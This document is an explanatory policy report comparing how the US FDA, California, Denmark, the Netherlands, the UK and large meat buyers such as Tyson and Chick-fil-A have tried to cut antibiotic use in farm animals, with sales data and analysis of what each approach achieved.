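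Resistant bacteria can then reach people through meat. In a study completed in 1984, health officials in Seattle and the surrounding county compared *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning, from patients and from poultry in shops. About 30% of the bacterial samples from patients were resistant to the antibiotic tetracycline, as were 33% of those from poultry. The similar rates suggest that the bacteria were passing from chickens to people, but do not show whether growth promotion or some other use of antibiotics had made them resistant.

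### Why the FDA asked instead of ordering

In 1977 the FDA proposed to withdraw its approval for low doses of penicillin and tetracyclines in animal feed. Critics objected that there was too little evidence that resistant bacteria from animals commonly made people seriously ill. Congress told the agency to hold off until researchers had studied the question further. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, blames heavy lobbying by the drug and livestock industries in its *Executive Summary of Citizen Petition to the Food & Drug Administration* (2026).

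Congress had in effect told the FDA to wait for more evidence, but in 1980 the National Academy of Sciences reported that existing data could neither prove nor disprove the danger, and that the studies needed to measure it might be impossible. A 1988 review found plenty of indirect evidence of a hazard but still little direct evidence. The FDA dropped the 1977 proposals in 2011, according to *The Most Medicated Bird on the Table* (2026), a fact sheet by Farm Forward, a group that campaigns on farming.

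In principle the law favours the FDA, which can withdraw approval for any use "not shown to be safe", but a drug company can contest the decision. According to the FDA's timeline, the agency opened its case against fluoroquinolones in poultry in 2000 and won it in 2005. The growth policy covered seven classes of antibiotics, so handling them one at a time at that pace would have taken 35 years. The FDA could have run several cases at once, but each would have taken up scientists' and lawyers' time. The agency argued in its *Guidance for Industry on New Animal Drugs* (2013) that a cooperative approach would be the most effective.

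Health, consumer and environmental groups disagreed, and in 2011 they sued the agency in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. United States Food and Drug Administration* to make it act on its old findings. They won in the district court, but in 2014 an appeals court ruled that the FDA could reasonably seek voluntary changes instead. Advocates petitioned again in 2016, and the agency turned them down, citing the voluntary steps companies were taking.

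Companies often make pledges to prevent a law, but here the pledge also helped the regulator resist demands that it use its powers. The FDA published a draft of its policy to limit growth promotion in 2010, before the groups sued, although Earthjustice suggests that the lawsuit prompted the policy. The lawsuit may still have added to the pressure to finish it.

### What the drug companies agreed to change

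In April 2012, the FDA recommended in Guidance 209 that farmers use medically important antibiotics only when necessary for animals' health, and only with a vet's involvement. The agency counted disease prevention as necessary for health, so the first recommendation ruled out growth promotion but not routine use in healthy animals.

Guidance 213, the FDA's *New Animal Drugs and New Animal Drug Combination Products* (December 2013), turned these principles into requests to the companies that held the drug approvals. It covered only drugs given in feed or water, which usually go to whole herds or flocks. The FDA asked each company to say within three months whether it intended to take part. Participating companies would then apply to remove growth promotion from their labels and to stop over-the-counter sales. Farmers would need a prescription for drugs given in water and a vet's written order,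 called a veterinary feed directive, for drugs given in feed.

The companies had three years, until December 2016, to make the changes. They could also add disease treatment, control or prevention to a product's label if they had scientific support, according to The Poultry Site's *New Feed Antibiotic Rules Shift Oversight to Veterinarians* (2013). A company might therefore lose one use of a product and gain another.

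The changes were voluntary, but 25 of the 26 companies soon agreed in writing to work with the FDA. Food Poisoning Bulletin's *FDA Update on Guidance #213* reports that these 25 accounted for 99.95% of sales of the affected products. By January 2017, the companies had given up 84 of the 292 affected approvals, moved 93 to prescription and put the other 115 under the veterinary feed directive.

Only 31 of the approvals had listed growth as a use, and the companies removed it from all of them. Most of the affected products had never been approved for growth, so the main change for those was that farmers now needed a vet's authorization to use them. The 84 abandoned approvals are also weaker evidence of change than they appear, because a company can hold an approval for a product it no longer sells.

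The companies probably agreed so readily because they could still sell the same drugs to the same farms for prevention, which was a large market. If all of them dropped the growth claim, none would lose growth sales to a rival. In Segerson and Miceli's terms, the pledge looked cheap compared with years of hearings that might have ended in a wider ban. Sales soon fell, however, so the pledge did cost them something.

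### How a label became law

Vets may prescribe many drugs for purposes not on the label. Federal law forbids this for medicated feed, so using the feed for growth after the label changed would be illegal, as the FDA explained in Guidance 213. The agency's 2015 rule on veterinary feed directives set out how vets authorise medicated feed and what records vets, feed suppliers and farmers must keep. FDA inspectors can examine those records, although the agency planned to focus at first on educating people about the rules.

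The promise by 26 companies thus bound every American farmer who bought their medicated feed, even those who hadn't agreed to it. It also meant that no farmer was at a disadvantage for being the first to stop using antibiotics for growth, because neighbouring farmers had to stop too.

The companies would also find the promise hard to take back, because a company that wanted to restore growth promotion to a drug's label would have to persuade the FDA to approve it. Lorillard, by contrast, could leave the cigarette advertising code whenever it liked.

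### Sales before and after

Drug companies must report to the FDA each year the amount of antibiotics they sell for use in farm animals. The agency's figures show that sales of medically important antibiotics fell steeply, stayed roughly level for years and then jumped.

| Year | Sales (million kg) | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 9.7 | Peak year |
| 2016 | 8.4 | −14% |
| 2017 | 5.6 | −33% |
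| 2018 | 6.0 | +9% |
| 2022 | 6.2 | +4% |
| 2023 | 6.1 | −2% |
| 2024 | 7.1 | +16% |

The FDA's *Supporting Antimicrobial Stewardship in Veterinary Settings* (2023) attributes the 33% drop in sales in 2017 to the policy. No other explanation seems likely for so large a fall in the year the rules took effect. But some farmers may have stocked up in 2016, while they could still buy the drugs without a vet's order. Sales would then have fallen more steeply than use in 2017, and part of the 2018 rise would be farmers returning to normal buying.

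About a third of the decline between 2015 and 2017 came before the deadline. The policy probably caused some of that early decline, since companies could change their labels early and farmers knew the deadline was coming. But food companies were also cutting back under public pressure (Held 2026, *Sales of Antibiotics for Farm Animals Spiked in 2024*), and big chicken producers had made their own pledges. The sales figures don't show how much each of these causes contributed.

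As with climate targets, the choice of base year matters. The FDA points out that sales in 2024 were 27% below the 2015 peak. They were also about 28% higher than in 2017, the first year under the new rules.

The national total also combines very different trends for different animals. Between 2017 and 2023, sales for chickens fell by 45%, while sales for cattle rose by 7.8% and for pigs by 32.6%, according to CIDRAP's *FDA report shows small decline in sales of antibiotics for food-producing animals*. Farm Forward calculates that, adjusted for the animals' weight, sales for turkeys in 2024 were the highest in the FDA's data. They rose by 33% in a single year, from below their 2016 level in 2023 to 14% above it in 2024. All these farmers faced the same federal rules, so the rules alone cannot explain why chicken producers kept cutting back and pig producers did not.

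### Why sales jumped in 2024

The FDA's *Questions and Answers* says that sales normally vary from year to year and mentions several disease outbreaks in 2024. Avian metapneumovirus, which infects the airways of poultry, spread through American flocks, and bird flu continued to affect poultry and dairy cattle. Antibiotics do not work on viruses, but vets may use them against the bacterial infections that follow.

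Disease in poultry can explain only part of the rise. Chickens and turkeys together accounted for about 12% of sales in 2023 and 15% in 2024. Based on those shares and the national totals, sales for poultry rose by roughly 0.3 million kilograms, out of a total increase of about 1 million. Most of the rest was for cattle and pigs. Bird flu in dairy cows may have contributed, but it does not explain the rise in sales for pigs.

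Steven Roach of the Food Animal Concerns Trust, which campaigns for less antibiotic use on farms, doubted the explanation even for chickens, for which antibiotic sales rose by almost 80%. In CIDRAP's *US sales of antibiotics for livestock climbed 16% last year*, Roach blames the rise on the failure to end antibiotic use in animals without a diagnosed infection and the lack of targets for reducing use. Those gaps help explain why nothing prevented the rise, but they also existed during the plateau, so they do not explain why sales rose in 2024.

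Between 2021 and 2023 the FDA used the same voluntary method to end the remaining over-the-counter sales, and again every affected company either changed its labels or gave up its approvals. In 2024 farmers needed a vet's authorisation for every medically important antibiotic, so purchases without a vet do not explain that year's rise in sales, the largest Roach could recall. A vet can refuse an unnecessary order, but no rule limits the total amount that vets may authorise.

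The 2024 figures were still the latest in Farm Forward's November 2026 analysis. Drug companies had to report their 2025 sales to the FDA by the end of March 2026, but the agency usually takes months to publish a summary, and it released the 2024 figures in December 2025. The 2025 figures should help show whether 2024 was a bad year for disease or the start of a new trend.

### Growth under another name

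The FDA has called its policy a success and used it as the model for later requests. The policy did change the labels, but the change was meant to slow resistance, which depends on how much of the drugs animals receive, for how long and at what dose.

Earthjustice describes growth promotion and prevention as "largely overlapping". After 2017, a pig farmer who had been adding an antibiotic to feed to speed up growth could ask a vet to authorise the same drug to prevent a disease, provided the label allowed it. The pigs might well grow faster too. If every farmer had done this, sales would hardly have changed. The fall in sales in 2017 is therefore good evidence that relabelling growth promotion as prevention did not cancel out the policy, though it does not show how much relabelling took place.

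Under Guidance 213, a vet should order preventive antibiotics only against a specific disease, for animals at risk of it, and when there is no reasonable alternative. The FDA gives the example of cattle that are likely to fall ill after the stress of transport. It would not accept giving a drug to healthy animals with no sign of a particular risk. But its list of risk factors includes poor ventilation and extreme temperatures, which a farmer can often do something about. How much the guidance limits preventive use therefore depends largely on how hard a vet presses a paying client to improve these conditions before ordering the drug.

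The FDA has no baseline for judging how much growth promotion has ended, because before 2017 companies could sell one product for both growth and disease, and the sales figures did not show which use the farmer intended. A similar use may also have survived, and Earthjustice and its fellow petitioners are asking the FDA to withdraw approval for this use, which they call "maintenance of growth".

### Drugs with no stopping date

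Even when prevention is justified, a drug's label may not limit how long farmers can use it. The FDA (2026) has identified more than 100 medically important drugs for use in feed that have at least one approved use with no defined duration. Many date from decades ago, when companies did not have to define one. Farmers may feed tylosin to beef cattle continuously, in some cases for as long as 100 days, to reduce liver abscesses. People do not take tylosin, but bacteria that become resistant to it may also resist related human drugs, as CIDRAP's *FDA issues new guidance on antibiotic use in food-producing animals* explains.

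The FDA announced in September 2016 that it would address this problem next. It published a concept paper in 2021, a draft in 2023 and the final version, Guidance 273, in February 2026. Drug companies have about three years to revise their labels, so some changes may not be made until 2029, more than 12 years after the announcement.

In Guidance 273, the FDA asks companies to state a typical and a maximum duration of use, and it rejects instructions such as "feed until market weight". Once a label carries a maximum, exceeding it in feed will be illegal. The legal backstop is weak, because the FDA has promised only to consider using its powers if too few companies act within about three years.

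Companies will propose the limits, based on how long the animals are at risk. Roach told CIDRAP that this would probably have little effect on the amount of antibiotics used, because the companies do not have to weigh the risk to human health. Roach's organisation and its allies had asked for a default maximum of 21 days, with companies supplying safety data if they wanted longer. Under the FDA's approach, a disease that threatens cattle for 100 days could justify a 100-day limit, which would make current practice official without shortening it.

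### Sales are not use

Sales figures show how many kilograms of a drug were sold, but not which animals received it, the dose, the duration or the reason. When the FDA published Guidance 213 in 2013, it said it was looking for better ways to measure the policy's effect. Ten years later it still called sales an "imperfect indicator" of use. It had funded pilot studies and explored a partnership with industry, but the United States still has no nationally representative system for recording antibiotic use on farms.

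Congress has also prevented the FDA from naming individual drug companies in its sales reports. Outsiders can therefore see that tetracycline sales rose by 20% in 2024, but not which companies sold more. They can check whether each company changed its labels, but not whether it then promoted the same drugs heavily for prevention.

In June 2026 more than 60 organisations petitioned the FDA to close these gaps. According to *Greens’ petition targets livestock antibiotic use* (Wallace, 2026), they want the agency to end approvals for prevention, limit most group dosing to 21 days, collect data on use and set reduction targets, as some European governments have done. They cite government surveys in which more than half of American cattle feedlots, including over 30% of the largest, used no antibiotics in feed. This shows that many farms can manage without medicated feed, but it does not prove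 that all can, because farms that buy younger or more stressed animals may face more disease.

### California's stricter law

California went further than the FDA. In 2014 Governor Jerry Brown vetoed a bill that would largely have turned the agency's voluntary policy into state law. His reason was that the major producers had already committed to that policy. The next year he signed a stricter bill, Senate Bill 27, which took effect in January 2018.

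| | Federal policy | California's law |
|---|---|---|
| How it restricts farmers | Through the drug's label and a vet's order | Directly, as well as through a vet's order |
| Growth promotion | Removed from labels | Banned |
| Prevention | Allowed for a specific disease risk | Allowed for an elevated risk, but not in a regular pattern |
| Data | National sales | The state must also gather data on use |

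The ban on regular preventive use is the main difference. A California farmer cannot lawfully give every new batch of animals the same antibiotic as a matter of routine. But a vet can order the drug when the animals face an elevated risk of a particular disease, so the law also relies on vets' judgement. The fines are modest. A first violation brings up to $250 a day, which is 2.5 cents an animal for a feedlot with 10,000 cattle, and later violations bring up to $500 a day.

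The FDA's published sales figures do not separate California's farms from the rest of the country, so they cannot show whether the state's stricter law has made a difference.

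## National targets with penalties in reserve: Denmark, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom

Denmark, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom all adopted targets for how much antibiotic their farmers used. The FDA never set such a target, though it restricted what American farmers could use antibiotics for. In the three European countries, farmers' and vets' organisations did much of the work, while governments kept penalties or new laws in reserve. Dutch and British sales of farm antibiotics fell by more than half.

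### Measuring use per kilogram of animal

A country with more animals usually needs more antibiotics, so the standard measure divides the weight of active ingredient by the weight of the livestock. If farmers use 2,000 kg of active ingredient on animals that weigh 40 million kg in total, use is 50 milligrams per kilogram (mg/kg).

The livestock weight used to calculate antibiotic use per kilogram is partly a convention. Britain used to count each slaughtered chicken as 1 kg and each pig as 65 kg, roughly what they weigh when they are treated (AbuOun, Broadfoot and colleagues, 2025, *UK Veterinary Antibiotic Resistance and Sales Surveillance Report*). It has now adopted the EU's newer weights of 2.4 kg and 120 kg, and counts more types of cattle and poultry. These changes raised the calculated weight of the national herd by 74% and cut the figure for use per kilogram by 43%, although no animal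 received a smaller dose. The government recalculated all the earlier years and published both series, so the change doesn't distort the trend. The British figures below use the new weights.

Measuring antibiotic use by weight can also mislead when farmers switch drugs. Suppose a farmer gives pigs 50 mg/kg a year of a drug with a daily dose of 20 mg/kg, which is 2.5 days of treatment. If the farmer switches to a drug with a daily dose of 5 mg/kg, the same 2.5 days take only 12.5 mg/kg. Use measured by weight falls by 75%, but the pigs spend just as long on antibiotics. Dose-based measures avoid this problem by dividing the amount of each drug by its standard daily dose to give an approximate number of treatment days. British egg producers record the actual days. In 2024 the average hen was on antibiotics for 0.28 days out of every 100.

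### Denmark: an industry halt, then yellow cards

A vet who profits from selling antibiotics has a reason to prescribe more of them. In 1995 Denmark limited that profit to 5–10%, according to *Comparison of the antimicrobial consumption in weaning pigs in Danish sow herds*. The government also banned avoparcin that year, an antibiotic that farmers used to promote growth in livestock.

Danish poultry producers voluntarily stopped using all antibiotic growth promoters in 1998. Pig producers stopped that year for pigs being fattened for slaughter, and by the start of 2000 for newly weaned piglets. Accounts differ on how voluntary the pig industry's decision was. *Comparison of the antimicrobial consumption* calls it an industry initiative, while *Characterisation of antimicrobial usage in Danish pigs in 2020* describes a national ban. According to *Restrictions on antimicrobial use in food animal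 production*, producers acted first and a comprehensive ban followed in 2000. The government had already banned one growth promoter when producers acted, so they had good reason to expect more bans.

Total antibiotic use in Danish animals fell by 35% between 1996 and 2003, but use for treating disease roughly doubled, largely because weaned piglets needed more treatment. If all use in 2003 was for treatment, then growth promotion accounted for about two-thirds of use in 1996, and the increase in treatment offset about half of the reduction from ending it. The growth promoters had probably been preventing some disease in piglets.

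Denmark could see where antibiotics were being used because it had set up VetStat, a national prescription database, in 2000. Pharmacies, feed mills and vets report the drug, the amount, the reason for treatment, the age group and the herd. *Close to a Decade of Decrease in Antimicrobial Usage* (Antunes and Jensen, 2020) uses these records to track monthly use on individual pig farms from 2010 to 2017. A study like this would be impossible with American data, which show only national sales.

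The database also allowed the government to single out the heaviest users. Its yellow card scheme of 2010 aimed to cut antibiotic use in pigs by 10% by 2013. The *EMA and EFSA Joint Scientific Opinion*, by the EU's medicines and food safety agencies, describes how it worked:

1. The government set a limit on daily doses for each age group, initially at twice the average.
2. If a farm exceeded the limit, its vet had to provide a plan with specific steps to reduce use.
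3. Ultimately, the authorities could issue an injunction. They could then inspect the farm unannounced, and the farmer could no longer renew prescriptions for antibiotics in feed or water, or keep such drugs on the farm.
4. The farmer paid for the injunction and the inspections.

Between 2009 and 2011, antibiotic use per pig fell by 25%, far exceeding the target two years early. Most of the reduction was in drugs given by mouth for gut disease. The drop was probably too large to have come only from farms above the limit, so others may have cut back to avoid reaching it. Chronic pleuritis, a lung disease that inspectors can detect at slaughter, remained about as common as before. All Danish pig farms faced the scheme at once, so there is no comparison group, but a fall of this size just as the penalties took effect is fairly strong evidence that they worked.

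Denmark produces about 28 million pigs a year and remains one of the world's largest pork exporters. The restrictions clearly did not destroy the industry, though they may have cost farmers money.

Danish animals received 87.46 tonnes of antibiotics in 2024, just under 1% more than the year before, and 84% of that went to pigs, according to the DTU National Food Institute's *DANMAP 2024 shows low resistance in Danish chicken meat* (2025). Resistance continued to rise in pigs, although the institute found no major changes since 2019 in the bacteria it monitors in healthy animals. Resistance to drugs important for people was very low or absent in those bacteria.

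Danish political parties have agreed to cut antibiotic use by 8% by 2027. To meet this target, the government proposed in December 2025 to lower the yellow card limit by 20%, according to Tridge's *Denmark will significantly reduce the limit on the use of antibiotics* (2025). It could do this by changing a number in an existing rule, without negotiating a new pledge.

### The Netherlands: a benchmark for every farm

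In the 2000s, Dutch farmers used more antibiotics than farmers in many other industrialised countries. Outbreaks of multi-resistant bacteria, including a livestock-associated strain of MRSA, then led to public and political pressure for cuts. The government set targets to cut use from 2009 levels by 50% by 2013 and 70% by 2015, according to *A summary index for antimicrobial resistance in food animals in the Netherlands*.

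Two officials from the Dutch agriculture ministry describe the policy in *Make science evolve into a One Health approach* as self-regulation combined with public surveillance and enforcement. Farmers' organisations could decide how to reach the targets, but recording all antibiotic use in central databases was compulsory. The threat of further rules was credible because the government was already imposing some and could see from the databases whether the industry was meeting the targets.

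The independent Netherlands Veterinary Medicines Institute (SDa) compares farms' antibiotic use with a benchmark for acceptable use and a higher action threshold. A farm above the action threshold is expected to work with its vet to reduce its use. Every professional farmer must have a contract with one vet, and since 2012 only vets may dispense antibiotics, according to *The development and application of performance indicators to assess veterinarians' adherence*. A farmer whose vet refuses an unnecessary prescription therefore can't simply get the drug from another vet.

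The Dutch system relies heavily on vets who depend on farmers for their income. *European perspectives on efforts to reduce antimicrobial usage in food animal production* reports that younger vets in particular found it hard to resist what farmers wanted. The institute also benchmarks vets' prescribing. Dutch vets generally view this benchmarking positively, possibly because a vet can tell a client that both will look bad if the farm's figures go up.

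Dutch sales of veterinary antibiotics fell 56%, from 495 tonnes in 2009 to 217 tonnes in 2013. The country therefore beat its first target, but it missed the second. Sales in 2014 were 58% below the 2009 level, and *The Next Step to Further Decrease Veterinary Antibiotic Applications* later put the fall over ten years at almost 70%. By 2022 use was down 77.4%. The early cuts were probably the easiest, as farmers gave up treatments their animals hardly needed.

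Resistance in the bacteria that Dutch researchers monitor in farm animals fell after antibiotic use fell. There is less evidence on costs, but *Can Improved Farm Biosecurity Reduce the Need for Antimicrobials in Food Animals?* summarises a study of 94 dairy farms where antibiotic use fell by 17% between 2009 and 2012 and vet costs per cow also fell. Those farms combined restrictions on antibiotics with advice on managing their herds.

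Antibiotic use in a sector can rise sharply even with close monitoring. Total Dutch use fell by 6.8% in 2025, but use in chickens raised for meat rose by 24.7%, according to PoultryMed's *Dutch Poultry Sector Faces Setback as Broiler Antibiotic Use Surges in 2025* (2026). Among conventional chicken farms, 56% were above the action threshold. A threshold works well for identifying a few careless farms, but when more than half exceed it, the cause is more likely to be disease or the way the whole sector raises its birds. Some farms also exceed the limits year after year despite benchmarking, and Dutch researchers quoted in WUR's *We aim to reduce the number of structural high-volume users of antibiotics* (2024) see these farms as the main remaining problem.

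### The United Kingdom: targets written by the industry

Britain relied more on the industry's own promises. In 2016 RUMA (Responsible Use of Medicines in Agriculture), an alliance of farming and food organisations, formed a task force with a specialist vet and a leading farmer from each of eight sectors, as *Progress and Challenges* describes. The task force set voluntary targets for 2017 to 2020 and for 2021 to 2024, and its third set runs to 2029.

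UK sales of antibiotics for food-producing animals fell 57% between 2014 and 2024, from 36.0 mg/kg to 15.6. They had already reached 22.9 mg/kg in 2016, according to the government's *UK-VARSS 2024 Highlights*, so almost two-thirds of the fall came before the first target period began. Some farmers may have acted early because they knew targets were coming, but the whole fall can't be credited to the targets. Sales have barely changed since 2022.

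The targets also varied widely in how much they demanded.

| Sector | Target for 2024 | Use in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 42.7 mg/kg | 50.0 mg/kg | Missed |
| Chickens raised for meat | 10.4 mg/kg | 4.7 mg/kg | Met |
| Turkeys | 24.6 mg/kg | 19.7 mg/kg | Met |
| Laying hens | 1% of days | 0.28% of days | Met |
| Gamebirds | 6.24 tonnes | 10.3 tonnes | Missed |

Egg producers were treating hens on about 0.67% of days in 2016, when their data begin, so they could have increased their antibiotic use by almost half and still met their target of 1%. The pig sector missed its target of a 30% cut between 2020 and 2024, but still reduced its use by 18%.

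Farm assurance schemes provide some of the enforcement. They inspect farms and let those that meet their standards use a label, so a farm that loses its certificate may also lose customers who insist on one. The Lion scheme, which covers most British egg production, requires extra veterinary supervision and looks for heavy users of antibiotics. Its members may use fluoroquinolones, which are among the most important drugs for people, only after other treatments have failed and the scheme has reviewed the case. Red Tractor, which covers several kinds of farming, requires less of dairy farmers. Since February 2025, their herd health plans have had to address the antibiotics that cows receive when they stop producing milk between calves. This ensures that farmers and vets discuss the treatment but doesn't in itself limit its use.

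### What British data leave out

Drug companies have been legally required to report British sales of veterinary antibiotics since 2005, but the government depends on records that each sector collects voluntarily to know which animals received the drugs. In 2024 these records covered 97% of pig production and at least 85% of the poultry, egg, gamebird and fish sectors, but only 39% of dairy and 8% of sheep. The beef data were too sparse to publish. Cattle, sheep and goats make up about 59% of the weight of British livestock, so most of it is in sectors with poor data.

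Antibiotic use is rising in at least one of those gaps. AbuOun and colleagues estimated that calves received about four days of oral treatment each in 2024, more than twice the 2016 level. They subtracted recorded use in pigs and birds from sales of products that can be given to any of the three. FarmingUK's *Calf crypto pressure drives 143% rise in antibiotic sales* (2026) reports that sales of one antibiotic for a gut infection in calves rose by 143% in five years. The cattle industry has asked for a target on calves. Sheep farmers may soon have their own national reporting system, according to FarmingUK's *New antibiotic reporting plan aims to prove low use on sheep farms* (2026). Its stated purpose is to show that sheep farmers use few antibiotics, which may well be true, but the farms that volunteer their data first are probably among the better ones.

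Sales figures also leave out drugs that vets import under special permits. Recorded imports grew from 1.1 tonnes in 2022 to 9.6 tonnes in 2024, mostly because a feed product for pigs was no longer sold in Britain. Adding imports would turn the 2024 drop in sales, from 15.9 to 15.6 mg/kg, into a slight rise, from about 16.3 to 16.4 mg/kg.

UK sales of antibiotics for food-producing animals rose by 2% in 2025, to 15.9 mg/kg, according to EconoTimes' *UK Food-Producing Animal Antibiotic Sales Rise 2%, Still 56% Below 2014* (2026). Yet recorded use fell by 11% in pigs, to 44.8 mg/kg, and by 18% in meat poultry. Cattle and sheep may account for the difference, but farmers also don't always use drugs in the year they are sold, and pig farms may have switched back from imports to British products. FarmingUK's *Animal antibiotic sales remain 56% below 2014 levels despite slight rise* (2026) mentions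 disease outbreaks in some sectors.

The long decline doesn't seem to have made British dairy cows sicker. Sales of antibiotic tubes for treating udder infections in milking cows fell by 60% between 2014 and 2024, and recent reports suggest that those infections became less common. Healthier cows need fewer antibiotics, so better health probably caused part of the decline.

Resistance has also fallen. In 2014–15, 57.7% of the *E. coli* samples from British pigs, chickens and turkeys were resistant to several drugs. The share fell to 26.6% by 2023–24, then rose to 29.0% the following year. But using less of a drug doesn't always reverse resistance to it. *Campylobacter* in British chickens is still often resistant to fluoroquinolones, although farmers now rarely use them on chickens. AbuOun and colleagues explain that resistance can persist if it doesn't put the bacteria at a disadvantage.

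*Antimicrobial resistance* (2025), a report by the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises public spending, found that Britain had made progress in reducing antibiotic use in animals but very little in reducing resistant infections in people. Prescribing antibiotics to people also contributes to resistance, and some resistant infections are caught abroad, so this finding doesn't show that the cuts on farms were useless.

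### Zinc and other substitutes

Farmers can also cut antibiotic use by substituting other products. For years, many European pig farmers put high doses of zinc oxide in piglets' feed to prevent diarrhoea after weaning. Zinc oxide is not an antibiotic, so it wasn't counted in the antibiotic figures, but it pollutes soil and can favour bacteria that are also resistant to antibiotics. Some of the earlier reduction in antibiotic use in pigs may therefore have depended on zinc oxide.

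The EU withdrew its approval of medicinal zinc products in 2022, and Danish farmers stopped using them between 2022 and 2023. Their use of the antibiotics neomycin and apramycin increased. The DTU National Food Institute (2024) attributes much of the rise in antibiotic use in piglets to the end of medicinal zinc and to growth in the number of piglets. The British pig industry also listed vaccine shortages and the loss of medicinal zinc among its reasons for missing the 2024 target.

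British pig farmers had been moving towards the same family of antibiotics for much longer. Their use of aminoglycosides, which include neomycin and apramycin, more than tripled between 2015 and 2024, while their total antibiotic use fell by 69%. Resistance to neomycin in pigs also rose. A target for total use may not reveal a shift like this, so Denmark and Britain also track the drugs most important for treating people. The Danish pig industry voluntarily stopped using one such group, the newer cephalosporins, in 2010. In Britain, the highest-priority drugs now make up less than 0.5% of antibiotic sales for food-producing animals.

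### What the EU added in 2022

The EU had banned antibiotic growth promoters in 2006, but farmers could still use the same drugs for prevention. Under rules that took effect in January 2022, they may no longer use antibiotics routinely or to make up for poor hygiene, inadequate care or bad farm management. A vet may prescribe antibiotics for prevention only in exceptional cases and only for an individual animal. Farmers may still treat a whole group after some animals fall ill if the disease is likely to spread and there is no suitable alternative. These rules are much stricter than the American policy, which still lets vets authorise preventive drugs for a whole herd.

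The EU rules also require every member country to collect data on antibiotic use by animal species, as Denmark already did. Britain had left the EU by then and revised its own rules in 2024.

The EU's rules came after Denmark and the Netherlands had made most of their reductions. For these two countries, the rules' main effect may be to stop farmers from going back to routine antibiotic use and to hold competitors in other member countries to the same standard. The rules haven't guaranteed further cuts. EMA's *New data on antimicrobials sales and use in animals in the EU* reports a small increase in sales across the EU, Iceland and Norway in 2024.

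### How much the threat contributed

Denmark offers the best evidence that penalties matter. Its industry's halt to growth promoters achieved a lot, but the use of antibiotics for treatment then grew. Use per pig dropped quickly once heavy users faced penalties. In the Netherlands, targets, compulsory records and benchmarks were all introduced within a few years, so it is hard to separate their effects. *A Review of the Effectiveness of Current US Policies on Antimicrobial Use* compares the Danish and Dutch programmes and finds that both set and enforced strict rules and reduction targets.

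Britain is the strongest case for voluntary targets, because it cut antibiotic sales by more than half without penalties like Denmark's. But British farmers already needed a vet's prescription, and drug companies already had to report their sales. Britain was also an EU member until 2020, so its farmers could expect any stricter European rules to apply to them too. Under the threat model, the chance of a law was therefore well above zero, even if British ministers never mentioned one.

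The loss of zinc put pressure on both the Danish and British pig industries. The Danish government moved to lower the limit at which farms face penalties after antibiotic use crept up. British pig producers missed their target and agreed a new one. British use still fell by 11% in 2025, while Denmark's lower limit is too recent to judge.

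## Pledges by buyers: restaurants, meat companies and antibiotic-free labels

A large buyer can change how farmers use antibiotics by buying only meat that meets its standard, even if the farmers have made no pledge. In the United States, this worked well for chicken but had much less effect on beef and pork.

### Why chicken came first

One company usually controls an American chicken's whole life. The company owns the birds and its vets oversee their medication, according to *Patient Perspective*, a presentation by a poultry vet (Opengart, 2024). Farmers raise the birds under contracts that require them to follow the company's health programme. So a restaurant chain only has to persuade the company, which can then impose a new antibiotic standard on all its farmers.

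Poultry producers used most of their medically important antibiotics in the hatchery. In 2013 more than 90% of chicks received one there, according to CIDRAP's *US poultry data show big reductions in key antibiotics* (2019). Randall Singer, who collects the industry's data, said companies had to make major changes in their hatcheries and chicken houses before they could stop using the drugs. Chickens reach slaughter weight within weeks, so they have less time to fall ill than pigs, which live for about six months.

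Beef cattle live longer still and often change owners. Ranchers raise the calves and feedyards fatten them, and both have higher costs without antibiotics. Price, Rogers and Lo (2022), in *Policy reforms for antibiotic use claims in livestock*, explain that ranchers spend more on supplements and on weaning calves, while feedyards feed cattle for longer on less energy-rich diets to prevent liver abscesses. Each owner needs a higher price from the next, and a hamburger chain buying the beef has no direct contract with the rancher.

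### What the labels allow

| Label | Medically important antibiotics | Antibiotics used only in animals |
|---|---|---|
| "No antibiotics ever" or "raised without antibiotics" | None | None |
| "No antibiotics important to human medicine" | None | Allowed |
| No antibiotic claim | Allowed on a vet's order | Allowed |

For chicken, the first two labels differ mainly over ionophores, antibiotics that producers use mostly against coccidiosis, a parasitic gut disease. Doctors never prescribe ionophores, so resistance to them doesn't directly harm patients. It could harm them indirectly if the same bacteria also resisted drugs that people take, as can happen with tylosin in cattle.

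Companies disputed the use of ionophores well before the restaurant pledges. In May 2007 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) let Tyson, the largest American chicken producer, label its chicken "raised without antibiotics". The USDA later withdrew approval because Tyson's feed contained ionophores, and approved a longer label about antibiotics "that impact antibiotic resistance in humans". Perdue and Sanderson Farms, which also used ionophores but made no such claims, sued, and a court ordered Tyson to stop advertising its chicken as raised without antibiotics, according to AVMA's *Tyson must stop advertising chicken as raised without antibiotics* (2008). Rival producers know the business and have a reason to challenge misleading claims, while shoppers can't tell what a chicken ate.

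### From "ever" to "important to human medicine"

In April 2015 Tyson said it expected to stop giving its chickens any antibiotics used in human medicine by September 2017. It would keep using ionophores, and its chief executive, Donnie Smith, did not permanently rule out human antibiotics, saying "we're not going to let chickens suffer". MPR News' *Tyson Foods to stop giving chickens antibiotics used by humans* (2015) adds that Perdue and Pilgrim's Pride had also announced significant cuts over the previous year.

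In 2017 Tyson went further than it had promised, announcing that it had eliminated all antibiotics, including ionophores, from its branded fresh and frozen chicken. In 2023 it brought ionophores back and said it would switch to the "important to human medicine" label by the end of the year, according to Food Safety News' *Tyson Foods to remove No Antibiotics Ever label by end of year* (2023). The change weakened the 2017 pledge but left Tyson roughly in line with its 2015 plan.

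Tyson justified the change mainly on grounds of animal health. Food Processing's *Tyson Alters Antibiotics Strategy, Labeling* (2023) quotes a company statement that "arbitrary reduction targets" for antibiotics are bad for animals, people and ecosystems. Opengart also cites affordable food and lower emissions as benefits. The health argument is reasonable, since a flock protected from coccidiosis may need less treatment later. Healthier birds are also more profitable, so Tyson had a commercial reason for the change too.

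Chick-fil-A promised in February 2014 that within five years all its restaurants would sell only chicken raised without any antibiotics (Nation's Restaurant News, *Chick-fil-A shifts its antibiotics-free commitment*). In spring 2024 it moved to a weaker standard "to maintain supply" (Chick-fil-A, *About our chicken supply*). Fortune's *Chick-Fil-A backtracking from its decade-old ‘no antibiotics ever’ pledge* (2024) also reports that the company feared it could not get enough antibiotic-free chicken. Tyson's retreat a few months earlier may have worsened the shortage. Cost probably mattered too, because a chain willing to pay more could presumably have persuaded more producers to meet the old standard.

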